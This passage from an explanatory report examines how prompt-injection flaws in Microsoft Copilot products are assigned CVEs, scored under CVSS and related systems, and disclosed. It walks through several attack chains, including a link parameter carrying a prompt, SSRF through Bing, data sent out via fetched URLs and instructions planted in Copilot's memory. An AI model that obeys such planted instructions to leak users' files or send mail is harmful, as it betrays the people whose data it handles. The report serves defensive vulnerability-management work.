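| The same email can use two exits, each with its own flaw and its own fix | Two | 4.2.11 |
| Two products contain the same faulty filter code | One, shared by both | 4.2.13 |
| Two products have similar faults in separate code | Two | 4.2.13 |
| The CNA can't tell whether two issues have separate fixes | One | 4.2.12 |
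| A fix leaves part of the flaw open | The old identifier or a new one | 4.2.8 |

The number of attack paths doesn't determine the number of CVEs. The EchoLeak email could have been about parental leave or travel expenses, but one fix to the filter would have stopped both versions. In the later ReLeak attacks, fixing one of the three exits would not necessarily have closed the others, which favours separate identifiers even though all three attacks began with an email.

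Rule 4.2.14 is relevant to whether all affected products should share one identifier assigned to the model. It covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, the CNA must assign a separate CVE to each known vulnerable implementation. If there is no secure way, the CNA must assign a single CVE. If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign a separate CVE to each implementation.

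The rule is easy to apply to databases because parameterised queries are a secure way to use them, but language models have no equivalent. If "secure" means that the model will never follow planted instructions, there is no known secure way to use it on untrusted text, so the rule favours assigning one CVE.

But "secure" could also mean that a successful injection can do little damage, for example because the kitchen-appliance company's warranty agent can look up only the claimant's own order. By this definition, a safe use exists, and a company that gives the agent the whole sales database has created a separate flaw in its own system.

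This second meaning fits the rule better, because the rule concerns how a product uses another product's functionality. The meaning is harder to apply to an enterprise copilot, which often needs both outside email and internal files to answer one question. The copilot's developer can block known routes for leaking data but cannot easily limit the model to data that the sender of an email may see. A CNA might reasonably remain uncertain, in which case rule 4.2.14 recommends a CVE for each implementation.

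By contrast, Rule 4.2.12 favours one identifier when the CNA is uncertain whether two issues have separate fixes. When in doubt, a CNA therefore tends to group flaws within one product under a single CVE but give flaws in different products separate CVEs. For prompt injection, each product with its own vulnerable design would probably get at least one CVE, and more if it has faults that developers can fix separately.

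### SearchLeak's three weaknesses

SearchLeak tests these rules because it joined several weaknesses into one attack. TechRadar lists the three that Varonis found:

- **Parameter-to-prompt injection:** a link could carry the attacker's instructions into Copilot's search page as if the user had typed them.
- **An HTML rendering race condition:** in a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. Here the flaw lay in how the page displayed HTML.
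- **Server-side request forgery in Bing:** Microsoft's search engine could fetch an address for the attacker, which allowed the attack to bypass the page's content security policy.

The attack needed all three weaknesses. The link delivered the instructions, the display flaw bypassed a safeguard on the page, and Bing provided a route for sending the data out. Varonis' account, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, describes each weakness as enabling the next. Microsoft published the whole chain as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. Version 4.1.0 of the rules applied then, but the revision history for 4.2.0 lists no change to the counting rules.

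Rule 4.1.10 seems to support a single identifier. Under this rule, CNAs should treat interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability as one vulnerability. The rule's example is a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of a block of memory) that happens only when an integer overflow has first produced a wrong number.

SearchLeak's weaknesses were less dependent on each other. Bing would fetch an outside address regardless of how Copilot handled links. A developer could have broken the attack by fixing Bing or by stopping the search page from accepting prompts in links, but either fix alone would have left the other weakness in place. Under Rule 4.2.11, vulnerabilities with separate fixes should get different identifiers.

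But each weakness must also count as a vulnerability without the others. TechRadar reports that the three could do little harm separately. A prompt in a link might affect an answer without sending any data to the attacker. The display flaw was of little use without attacker-controlled content on the page, and a fetch by Bing reveals confidential data only if the requested address contains it. If that assessment is right, Microsoft had a good reason to treat the complete leak as one vulnerability.

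The harm is a stronger justification than the claim that the three weaknesses were inseparable. It also allows a separate identifier if a researcher shows that one of the weaknesses can cause harm elsewhere. Bing is the most obvious candidate because it is a different product and other pages might trust it in the same way.

Microsoft's records make it hard to check how consistently it applies such distinctions. On 22 May 2026, less than two weeks before the SearchLeak record, Microsoft published CVE-2026-42827 with the same title, one-sentence description and weakness type as that record. Under Rule 5.1.1, a record should contain enough information to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones, but an outsider can't tell from these descriptions whether CVE-2026-42827 covers a different entry route, exit or chain.

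According to the summary of the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should show exploit paths and the relationships between vulnerabilities when these affect the actual risk. The SearchLeak record could then have kept one identifier for the leak and shown that there were three places to fix.

### The AI Working Group's unpublished guidance

Since at least January 2025, the CVE Program has been trying to settle how its rules apply to AI. That month's CVE Board minutes (2025) describe an AI Working Group drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get identifiers. Board members supported a blog post to explain the group's findings and invite comments.

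By October 2025, the group had a draft playbook for organisations releasing products with AI features. It covered prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, in which software can run hidden code while loading a saved model. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models.

The minutes do not record how the draft would determine which prompt-injection flaws deserve a CVE. Members wanted more precise guidance on the difference between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. They had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

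A year later, the CVE Program does not appear to have published it. "Prompt attacks" appear in the notes from the July 2026 forum only in a summary of survey answers, as one of several risks of adopting AI. Version 4.2.0, approved the following month, has no special rule for them. The group's remark suggests where a CNA should usually look for the flaw, but CNAs still have to decide case by case whether an application has one.

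### A vulnerability in the product

Microsoft treated prompt injection as a product vulnerability when it assigned CVE identifiers to ShareLeak and SearchLeak. Rule 4.1.1 supports this approach because, under that rule, other CNAs should agree when a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability.

A prompt injection flaw in conventional versioned software has also received a CVE. In February 2025, a CVE record described how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker, from GitLab, a software development platform. The copy of the record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* gives the identifier CVE-2024-3303 and lists the affected versions, such as those from 17.7 up to but not including 17.7.4. It classifies the flaw as CWE-1427, a weakness type created for the improper handling of input used in prompts.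 Like records for ordinary software defects, it names a product, a harm and versions without the flaw.

The decision is harder when no filter or access rule fails. For example, a supplier's email might lead Copilot to give an employee the wrong bank account number for a payment, even though no data leaves the company and Copilot reads only messages the employee is allowed to read. A vendor could compare this to ordinary fraud, because the employee might have believed the email if they had read it directly.

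The difference is that the employee asked Copilot for the company's payment details and received the attacker's number as Copilot's answer. An outsider's text changed information that the company relies on, which plausibly violates integrity and an implicit security policy. The definition does not require a coding error. But an assistant can also be wrong without any attack, so a single bad answer would be weak evidence, and a CNA would need evidence that the planted text reliably caused the wrong answer.

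### A known property of language models

The objection to such CVEs is that they describe what language models generally do. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (September 2025) makes a version of this argument. To decide whether a model should get a CVE, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases.

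This is convincing only for the model itself. A CVE record that a particular model sometimes follows planted instructions would apply, with small changes, to every other language model. It would not identify the application in which those instructions can reach company files. NVIDIA makes one exception, for cases where an attacker poisons training data so that a specific set of model weights contains a hidden, repeatable behaviour. Users could then identify the compromised file and replace it.

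NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the website's developer has failed to control what reaches it. By the same reasoning, a flaw in Copilot belongs in a CVE record for Copilot. The comparison is weaker for fixes, because a Copilot developer has no defence as reliable as parameterised queries.

NVIDIA also describes CVEs as tracking discrete, fixable weaknesses, but the CVE Program's rules are broader. Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning an identifier whether or not a fix is available, so the lack of a complete fix is not a good reason to refuse an identifier. A property can also come to qualify even if everyone already knows about it. Rule 4.1.13 allows changes over time to create new vulnerabilities or new types of vulnerability, and one of its examples is the changing attitude towards protocols that send information without encryption.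 Engineers had always known that these protocols exposed data, but people stopped accepting the exposure.

Language models' tendency to follow instructions hidden in the content they read is a reason not to issue a CVE for the model, but it isn't enough to reject a report about a product that gives the model access to private files and lets a stranger's email influence what it does with them.

### A customer's configuration error

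Customers choose much of a low-code agent's design, which can affect whether a flaw qualifies for a CVE. Under rule 4.1.3.5, CNAs should not treat a change from the default settings as a vulnerability if the change is well documented or commonly understood and an authorised user made it.

Tenable's travel agent is a useful test case, even though Tenable attacked it with direct injection. If Copilot Studio's documentation makes clear that permission to edit a booking includes permission to change its price, the agent's builder made the main mistake. A CVE for Copilot Studio would do little to help other customers determine whether their own agents had the same problem.

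Version 4.2.0 expanded a one-sentence rule on insecure default settings into several tests. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, or if it has surprising security effects that the documentation doesn't adequately explain. They may decide otherwise when a default is consistently well documented and widely known.

In the warranty agent example, the same malicious text could steal the same data through either a configuration error or a platform vulnerability. If the appliance company chose a tool that searches the whole sales database, despite a clear warning and a narrower alternative, the flaw looks like a configuration error. If the platform gives every new form-reading agent that access by default and mentions it only in an obscure manual, the platform itself probably has a vulnerability.

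ShareLeak involved both the customer's configuration and the vendor's code. The customer connected the SharePoint lists and allowed the agent to send email, but according to Capsule Security, Copilot Studio joined the attacker's comment directly to the system instructions. Customers could have reduced the harm by restricting the agent's access. But if Capsule's account is correct, the flaw was in Microsoft's code, so a CVE for Copilot Studio was appropriate even where customers had given their agents too much access.

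## How is its severity scored?

EchoLeak has two official CVSS scores. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue that adds its own analysis to CVE records, gave it 7.5 (high). Both used the same formula, from CVSS version 3.1, so the 1.8-point gap comes from how each judged the attack.

### The formula and the two EchoLeak scores

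FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, builds the base score from eight metrics. The scorer picks a value for each from a short list. Seven of these values stand for fixed numbers, and the eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Microsoft on EchoLeak | NVD on EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
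| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information leaks | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
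| Integrity | How far the attacker can alter information | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability | Whether the attack makes the product unusable | None (0) | None (0) |

The first four metrics measure how easy the attack is, and the formula multiplies them:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Microsoft and NVD agree on this part. The formula then combines the three kinds of harm into an impact sub-score (ISS):

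ISS = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

NVD found harm only to confidentiality, which gives an ISS of 0.56. When scope is unchanged, impact is 6.42 × ISS, or 3.60. Adding the exploitability of 3.89 gives about 7.48. CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 7.5.

Microsoft also found a low impact on integrity, which raises the ISS to 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.657. Because Microsoft judged that the scope had changed, a different impact formula applies:

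Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72

The last term is negligible here. With a changed scope, the formula also multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08, giving just under 9.3, which rounds up to 9.3.

The scores therefore differ because of two judgements about Copilot. Microsoft decided that the attack reached beyond Copilot's security boundary (scope) and that it made some information less trustworthy (integrity). Changing only the scope in NVD's assessment would give 8.6, and changing only integrity would give 8.2. Both changes are needed to bring the score into the critical range, which begins at 9.0.

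### The scores of ShareLeak and SearchLeak

Microsoft gave ShareLeak a score of 7.5 in its CVE record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The base values are the same as NVD's for EchoLeak, so the score is likewise 3.89 plus 3.60, rounded up.

Microsoft's vector, the string that lists the chosen values, also includes optional metrics that don't affect the base score. Temporal metrics, which reflect the current situation, would reduce the score from 7.5 to 6.5 because ShareLeak had no available exploit code (a multiplier of 0.91) and had an official fix (0.95). Microsoft also marked confidentiality as especially important to customers, although FIRST leaves such environmental metrics to the organisations that use a product. With every value in the vector included, the formula gives 8.1, but the record shows only the base score of 7.5.

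Microsoft's advisory and the CVE record confirm that Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that score and a 7.5 from NVD, but TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported a rating of 10 out of 10.

Neither document contains a score of 10. TechRadar may have confused the score with Microsoft's separate severity label, "Critical". The published vectors couldn't produce a 10 either, because a flaw that harms only confidentiality and leaves scope unchanged can't score above 7.5.

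Microsoft and NVD disagree only on user interaction. Microsoft chose "required" because the victim had to click a link. This lowers the user interaction factor from 0.85 to 0.62 and exploitability to 2.84, and the total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5. NVD chose "none" on 8 June 2026, four days after Microsoft published the record and a week before The Hacker News described the malicious link. The record's one-sentence description doesn't mention a click, although Microsoft's vector already showed that the attack needed user interaction. Now that the details are public, 6.5 is the better-supported score. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* (2026) still lists the higher score of 7.5 next to a description of the malicious link.

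Microsoft has published other Copilot leaks with very similar descriptions but different CVSS vectors. All the assessments below have a network attack vector, no required privileges, high confidentiality impact and no availability impact.

| Flaw and scorer | Attack complexity | User interaction | Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | Low | None | Changed | Low | 9.3 |
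| EchoLeak, NVD | Low | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| ShareLeak, Microsoft | Low | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-26164, Microsoft | Low | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| SearchLeak, NVD | Low | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-26133, Microsoft | Low | Required | Unchanged | Low | 7.1 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft | Low | Required | Unchanged | None | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-42827, Microsoft | Low | Required | Unchanged | None | 6.5 |
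| CVE-2026-24299, Microsoft | High | Required | Unchanged | None | 5.3 |

### Is a routine question user interaction?

EchoLeak could not do harm until an employee asked Copilot a question that brought up the attacker's email. FIRST defines the user interaction metric as whether the attacker can exploit the flaw alone or another person must take part. On a literal reading, the employee takes part by asking the question. Changing the metric from "none" to "required" would reduce Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2 and NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5.

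Microsoft and NVD both scored user interaction as "none", and there is a reasonable case for that. The employee does nothing that security training could teach them to avoid, and someone who uses Copilot every day is likely to ask a question that triggers the attack eventually.

But FIRST's definition makes no exception for ordinary behaviour. Its example of required interaction is a flaw that an attacker can exploit only while an administrator installs an application, which is also a normal part of the administrator's job. "Required" therefore fits EchoLeak better. "Zero-click" accurately describes the attack, but it doesn't mean the same as "no user interaction".

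ShareLeak is much clearer, because no employee had to do anything. Readers can't tell from the public description of Microsoft's CVE-2026-26164 whether "none" means that nobody had to act or that somebody only had to ask a question.

### Does an attack that works only sometimes have low complexity?

Attack complexity is low if an attacker "can expect repeatable success". It is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and the attacker must therefore put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack on that particular target. Prompt injection falls between these definitions because it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

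EchoLeak's attacker couldn't control what the employee asked, which passages the search returned or whether the model followed the email's instructions. These are all reasons to rate the attack complexity "high". But the attacker needed no information about the company and could easily send the same email to many employees. FIRST also tells scorers to assume that the attacker already knows the product's weaknesses and default defences, so the work of getting past Microsoft's classifier doesn't make the complexity high.

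For ShareLeak, "low" seems right if the agent usually followed the instructions in the comment, since an attacker could submit the form again after a failure. "High" would be easier to defend if the attack rarely worked, and would cut the score from 7.5 to 5.9. FIRST sets no minimum success rate for calling an attack repeatable, and the metric has only two values. One scorer could therefore give the same value to attacks that succeed 95% and 40% of the time, while another could give them different values.

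Microsoft sometimes rates the attack complexity of a Copilot leak as high, as it did for CVE-2026-24299. CVE-2026-42827 and SearchLeak have the same description as that CVE, but Microsoft rated both as low complexity. Outsiders can't tell whether the difference reflects an unreliable model, an unusual condition in the product or something else.

### Where is the security boundary?

The scope metric depends on what FIRST calls a security authority, a mechanism that controls which users and programs may access which resources. Examples include an operating system and an application with its own permissions. Scope changes when a flaw in a component under one authority harms a resource that a different authority protects.

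If mail, SharePoint and Teams each count as a separate authority, EchoLeak exposed data that other components were protecting, and Microsoft was right to score the scope as "changed". But one could also treat a company's Microsoft 365 account as a single authority. Copilot read only what the employee was already allowed to read, so the attack would then have stayed within that authority, which supports NVD's "unchanged".

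One of FIRST's rules slightly favours Microsoft. A component that serves only the vulnerable application belongs to that application's scope, even if it has its own permissions. FIRST's example is a database that a single application uses. But mail and SharePoint serve the whole company, with or without Copilot, so the rule doesn't bring them into Copilot's scope.

Microsoft later marked scope as unchanged for ShareLeak and SearchLeak, although both also exposed data held in other services. Marking scope as "changed" would have given ShareLeak 8.6 instead of 7.5, and SearchLeak 7.4. More than half of the 1.8-point gap between ShareLeak and EchoLeak, which scored 9.3, therefore comes from a scope boundary that Microsoft appears to have drawn differently for two similar products.

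### How much harm did the attacks do?

The integrity scores have a similar problem. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and accuracy of information. EchoLeak didn't alter any files, but it inserted an image into Copilot's answer and kept the attacker's email out of the source references. These effects support Microsoft's "low" if Copilot's answer counts as information the targeted company relies on, while NVD's "none" makes sense if only stored data counts.

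Microsoft rated ShareLeak's integrity impact as "none", although the attacker made the agent abandon its task and send an email from the company. Those actions are at least as serious as altering an answer, so either ShareLeak's integrity value is too low or EchoLeak's is too high. Changing ShareLeak's value to "low" would raise its score to 8.2.

All nine assessments in the table rate the effect on confidentiality as high. For EchoLeak, this is a fair estimate of the worst reasonable case, because FIRST's "high" includes partial leaks with direct and serious consequences, and the attacker told the model to select the most sensitive information it had. The rating is still open to question, because "low" covers cases where an attacker gets some restricted information but can't control what they get, and EchoLeak's attacker couldn't choose the subject of the conversation. With "low", NVD's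 7.5 would fall to 5.3.

### What the base score leaves out

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk. The score is the same for every customer, which is a particular limitation for agents because each customer decides much of what its agents can do.

The base score has no field for an attack's success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be "low" or "high". A vendor could retrain its model so that an attack succeeds one time in fifty instead of one time in two, and the score might stay the same.

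The permissions a customer gives its employees don't affect the base score either. A successful attack on Copilot could expose much more at a company that lets every employee open most of its SharePoint sites than at one that limits each employee to a few folders, but EchoLeak has the same base score at both.

The same applies to the tools a customer attaches. If an attack needs a particular configuration, FIRST tells scorers to assume that the product has it. ShareLeak's 7.5 is therefore the score for an agent that can read sensitive records and send them to an outsider. A customer whose agent has no email tool or other way to send data out still sees 7.5 in the record.

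Customers can correct for some of this with environmental metrics, which replace the vendor's assumptions with their own. Take the warranty agent from earlier and suppose it has ShareLeak's flaw:

- If the agent can read only the claimant's own order, the company can set the confidentiality impact to "none", and the score becomes 0.
- If the agent can also read a few unimportant details about other customers' repairs, "low" gives 5.3.
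- If it can read the whole sales database and the company considers confidentiality especially important, the score becomes 9.3.

These figures exclude the temporal metrics. The scores vary from 0 to 9.3 depending only on what the company connected to the agent and how much it values the data. The environmental metrics still don't account for a measured success rate.

### Effects on other systems in CVSS 4.0

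FIRST removed the scope metric in CVSS 4.0. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists its replacement as separate confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings for the vulnerable system and for "subsequent" systems, which are other systems the attack affects.

Under CVSS 4.0, a scorer could treat the Copilot Studio agent in ShareLeak as the vulnerable system and SharePoint and Outlook as subsequent systems. Reading the customer lists would harm SharePoint's confidentiality, and sending an unauthorised email could count as harm to Outlook's integrity. Scorers might still disagree about where one system ends and the next begins, but a reader could see where each scorer placed the harm. In version 3.1, a Scope value of "Changed" doesn't identify which other system the attack affected or how.

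OWASP's scoring guidance for agents recommends considering every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools and connections to other agents, which could exaggerate the harm. For example, Copilot could reach an employee's whole mailbox, but EchoLeak did not expose all of it at once. FIRST's 3.1 rules limit the impact to an outcome the scorer is confident an attacker could achieve, and the same limit would be sensible here.

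Version 4.0 also divides required user interaction into passive and active. Asking a routine question, as in EchoLeak, fits "passive", which covers limited, involuntary participation, while clicking SearchLeak's link is closer to "active". A new metric, Attack Requirements, separates conditions in the target system from the difficulty of getting past its defences. None of these metrics measures how often a model follows injected instructions. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the new supplemental metrics add information about a flaw but don't change its score.

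### Microsoft's own severity labels

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's severity labels to AI. Injected text counted as a vulnerability only if it substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Microsoft called such manipulation "command injection", a term its CVE descriptions for Copilot still use. Severity depended on how the product used the manipulated response. It was higher if other people saw the response or if the response influenced decisions about them.

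By November 2024, Microsoft had made the classification more specific:

| What the injection allows | Label |
|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data, or acting with their privileges, without user interaction | Critical |
| The same, but with one or more clicks or other user interaction | Important |
| Only influencing the model's output | Content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |

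This makes severity also depend on whether the attacker harmed another user or only changed some text, which CVSS doesn't measure directly. That judgment can be hard to defend in practice. In the earlier example of the wrong bank account number, the attacker takes no data and performs no privileged action, so the 2024 table would treat the result as a content issue. Under the 2023 explanation, the same result could have deserved a higher severity because another person might act on it.

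SearchLeak required a click, which suggests "Important" under the table, but Microsoft labelled it "Critical". CVE-2026-26133 also required user interaction and had a higher CVSS score, at 7.1, but Microsoft labelled it "Important". Customers therefore can't work out the label from the CVSS score, or the score from the label. The different labels aren't necessarily a mistake, because Microsoft uses the table as a guideline, also considers ease of exploitation and may have revised the table since 2024.

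### SSVC and EPSS

CISA adds a different kind of assessment, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), to many CVE records. SSVC uses a decision tree to help an organisation decide how urgently to act. CISA fills in three of the answers: whether there is evidence of exploitation, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether its technical impact is partial or total.

For ShareLeak, CISA recorded no exploitation, an attack that could be automated and total technical impact. A copy of Microsoft's record for SearchLeak, which required each victim to click, shows that CISA recorded no exploitation, an attack that could not be automated and partial technical impact. The automation rating is useful for prompt injection because submitting a form thousands of times is easier than persuading thousands of people to click.

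These answers also involve judgement. CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact as partial and changed it to total three days later, according to the history of Microsoft's record. It marked Microsoft's CVE-2026-42827 as automatable but did not do the same for SearchLeak, although the two records have the same CVSS vector. CISA may have known more about the attacks than the records contain.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates daily the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. EchoLeak's estimate was 0.14% in mid-July 2025 and 11.3% in May 2026. By 16 November 2026 it had fallen to about 7.2%, still higher than the estimates for roughly 94% of listed flaws. A copy of Microsoft's record for SearchLeak showed an estimate of 0.5% in June 2026.

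EPSS estimates the likelihood of an attack, which a base score omits, but it's easy to misread for a product that runs on the vendor's servers. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before publishing the CVE, so the later increase in its EPSS score didn't mean that customers were in growing danger from that flaw. Attackers may try a technique long after it has stopped working. EPSS also gives one estimate for each CVE, so it doesn't account for whether a particular company's agent can access anything valuable.

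### A score for the agent as well as the flaw

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for what the agent can do. The current draft, v0.8, was announced in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for agent features that could make an attack worse. The published scores for EchoLeak, ShareLeak and SearchLeak use CVSS 3.1, so they can't serve as that starting point.

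An assessor gives each of ten features a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The features are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of surrounding context, unpredictable behaviour, lack of transparency, memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents and the ability to modify itself. The calculation is:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

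AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose a flaw in the warranty agent has a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.0 and a working demonstration. The agent gets 1 for acting without approval and 1 for taking instructions in natural language. It gets 0.5 each for limited tools, somewhat unpredictable behaviour and incomplete logs, and 0 for everything else. The sum is 3.5, which gives an uplift of about 1.0 and, without effective defences, an AIVSS score of 8.0.

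One objection is that this adds more subjective inputs to a score that experts already dispute. A second assessor might give the agent's tools, unpredictability and logs 1 each instead of 0.5, which would raise the score from 8.0 to 8.5. Disagreement about the defences would change the score much more. If the assessor kept the original feature values but considered the company's defences strong, the score would fall to 5.4. That is below the original CVSS score, even though OWASP describes CVSS as the baseline "risk floor".

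The weights also lack solid evidence. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an overview of the project, notes that formal validation is still under way and that no specification exists for linking AIVSS scores to CVE records. CVSS scores are also rankings, so 8 is worse than 4 but not twice as bad. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool based on the same ten features, therefore avoids arithmetic on CVSS scores and sorts flaws into groups instead. OWASP's own formula adds and multiplies scores, even though OWASP accepts that the distances between them have no fixed meaning and advises against averaging them or comparing decimals within a severity band.

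Defenders of AIVSS can reply that CVSS also relies on judgement. FIRST's committee assigned metric values and severity groups to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to fit the formula to those groups, accepting deviations of up to 0.5 points. Scorers then choose the values for each new flaw, and Microsoft's and NVD's scores for EchoLeak differed by 1.8 points. AIVSS at least makes assumptions about the agent visible, so a customer who disagrees with the value for the agent's tools or memory can change it.

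This is a good reason to record the ten features, but not to trust the final number. Nobody has shown that AIVSS predicts harm better than CVSS, and extra inputs can make assessors disagree more. In one OWASP example, a flaw scores 2.1 in CVSS and 7.1 in AIVSS, and OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on a patch. A company can reach that conclusion from the list of features without calculating a score. OWASP is also developing an SSVC-based approach for agents, which would use a series of questions to help companies choose what to do.

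## What happens between a researcher's report and publication?

Coordinated disclosure of an injection flaw can take many months. Capsule Security published ShareLeak nearly five months after finding it, although Microsoft had deployed a fix within eight weeks. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch, a flaw in its consumer Copilot.

### The standard process

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the investigation and repair in between. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors work together, publishes a guide to much the same process. For a flaw in an agent, the steps are usually these:

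1. The researcher sends the vendor a private report explaining how to repeat the attack.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and opens a case.
3. The vendor's analysts try to reproduce the attack.
4. They decide whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is.
5. Engineers write and deploy a fix.
6. The vendor, the researcher or both try the attack again.
7. The vendor pays a reward, called a bounty, if the report qualifies.
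8. The vendor publishes a CVE record if it has assigned an identifier.
9. The researcher publishes an article about the attack.

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) receives reports, tries to reproduce the attacks and works with the product's engineers on a fix. During this period, known as an embargo, Microsoft asks researchers to keep the details private.

Researchers can publish their findings before the CVE records are available. Cato Networks published ReLeak, the later set of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 3 December 2026, after Microsoft had fixed all three flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, two of the three CVE identifiers were still "reserved", meaning that the numbers existed but the records describing the flaws did not.

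### ShareLeak from discovery to publication

Two of the dates below come from Microsoft's CVE record, which MITRE hosts. The others come from VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, which draws heavily on Capsule's account.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Capsule finds the flaw | VentureBeat |
| 5 December 2025 | Microsoft confirms it | VentureBeat |
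| 30 December 2025 | Microsoft reserves the CVE identifier | MITRE |
| 15 January 2026 | Microsoft deploys the fix | VentureBeat |
| 22 January 2026 | Microsoft publishes the CVE record | MITRE |
| 15 April 2026 | Capsule publishes the details | VentureBeat |

VentureBeat gives the day Capsule found the flaw but not the day Capsule reported it. The report must have reached Microsoft by 5 December, so Microsoft took at most 11 days to confirm the flaw and between 41 and 52 days to fix it.

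Microsoft reserved the identifier 16 days before the fix. The reservation date doesn't show when Microsoft decided that ShareLeak deserved a CVE, because a CNA can reserve identifiers in batches before it knows how it will use them. The published record does not credit Capsule or anyone else with the discovery.

Capsule published the details 83 days after the record appeared. Microsoft fixed ShareLeak on its own servers and, as CSO Online reports, customers didn't need to do anything, so the delay wasn't needed to give them time to install a fix. Varonis waited much less time after the server-side fix for SearchLeak. Security.NL's *Microsoft 365 Copilot-lek maakte via één click diefstal e-mails mogelijk* reports that Microsoft patched SearchLeak on 4 June 2026, and Varonis published the details on 15 June. Capsule may have had a commercial reason for its timing, since it announced its funding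 on the day it published the details.

A company should check its agent's activity for signs of an attack from the day the agent began reading public form entries, if its logs go back that far. VentureBeat advises checking between 24 November and 15 January, but that period starts too late because the weakness existed before Capsule found it, and somebody else could have found it earlier.

### Reprompt and CoSnitch

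Varonis found Reprompt and CoSnitch in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, so the two cases are weaker evidence of how quickly Microsoft fixes its enterprise products.

Red Hot Cyber reports that Varonis notified Microsoft of Reprompt on 31 August 2025 and that Microsoft released a fix 135 days later, on 13 January 2026. The Next Web gives the same months. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the company reported the CoSnitch flaw in December 2025 and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026.

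CoSnitch also began with a link to Copilot. One parameter in the link contained the attacker's prompt, and another made Copilot run it as soon as the page loaded. The prompt told Copilot to search the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail and Google Drive, and send out what it found by fetching an address on the attacker's server. Varonis also found that when a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, the page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory.

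The German website Fame Systems reports that Microsoft quietly made a partial fix in February. Varonis mentions no such fix, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

The embargoes on Reprompt and CoSnitch overlapped, because Microsoft already had the CoSnitch report when it fixed Reprompt in January. Both attacks delivered a prompt through the same "q" parameter, so when Varonis published Reprompt that month, it explained part of CoSnitch, which Microsoft did not finish fixing until August. An outsider would still have needed to discover the separate parameter that ran the prompt automatically.

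The next table compares these times with those for other Copilot flaws. It gives ranges where only the month or an approximate reporting period is public. The ReLeak figures combine Infosecurity Magazine's patch dates with Punto Informatico's dates for the researchers' reports (between 29 July and 20 August 2026).

| Flaw | Product | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| ReLeak, code sandbox | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 28–50 |
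| ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | 41–52 |
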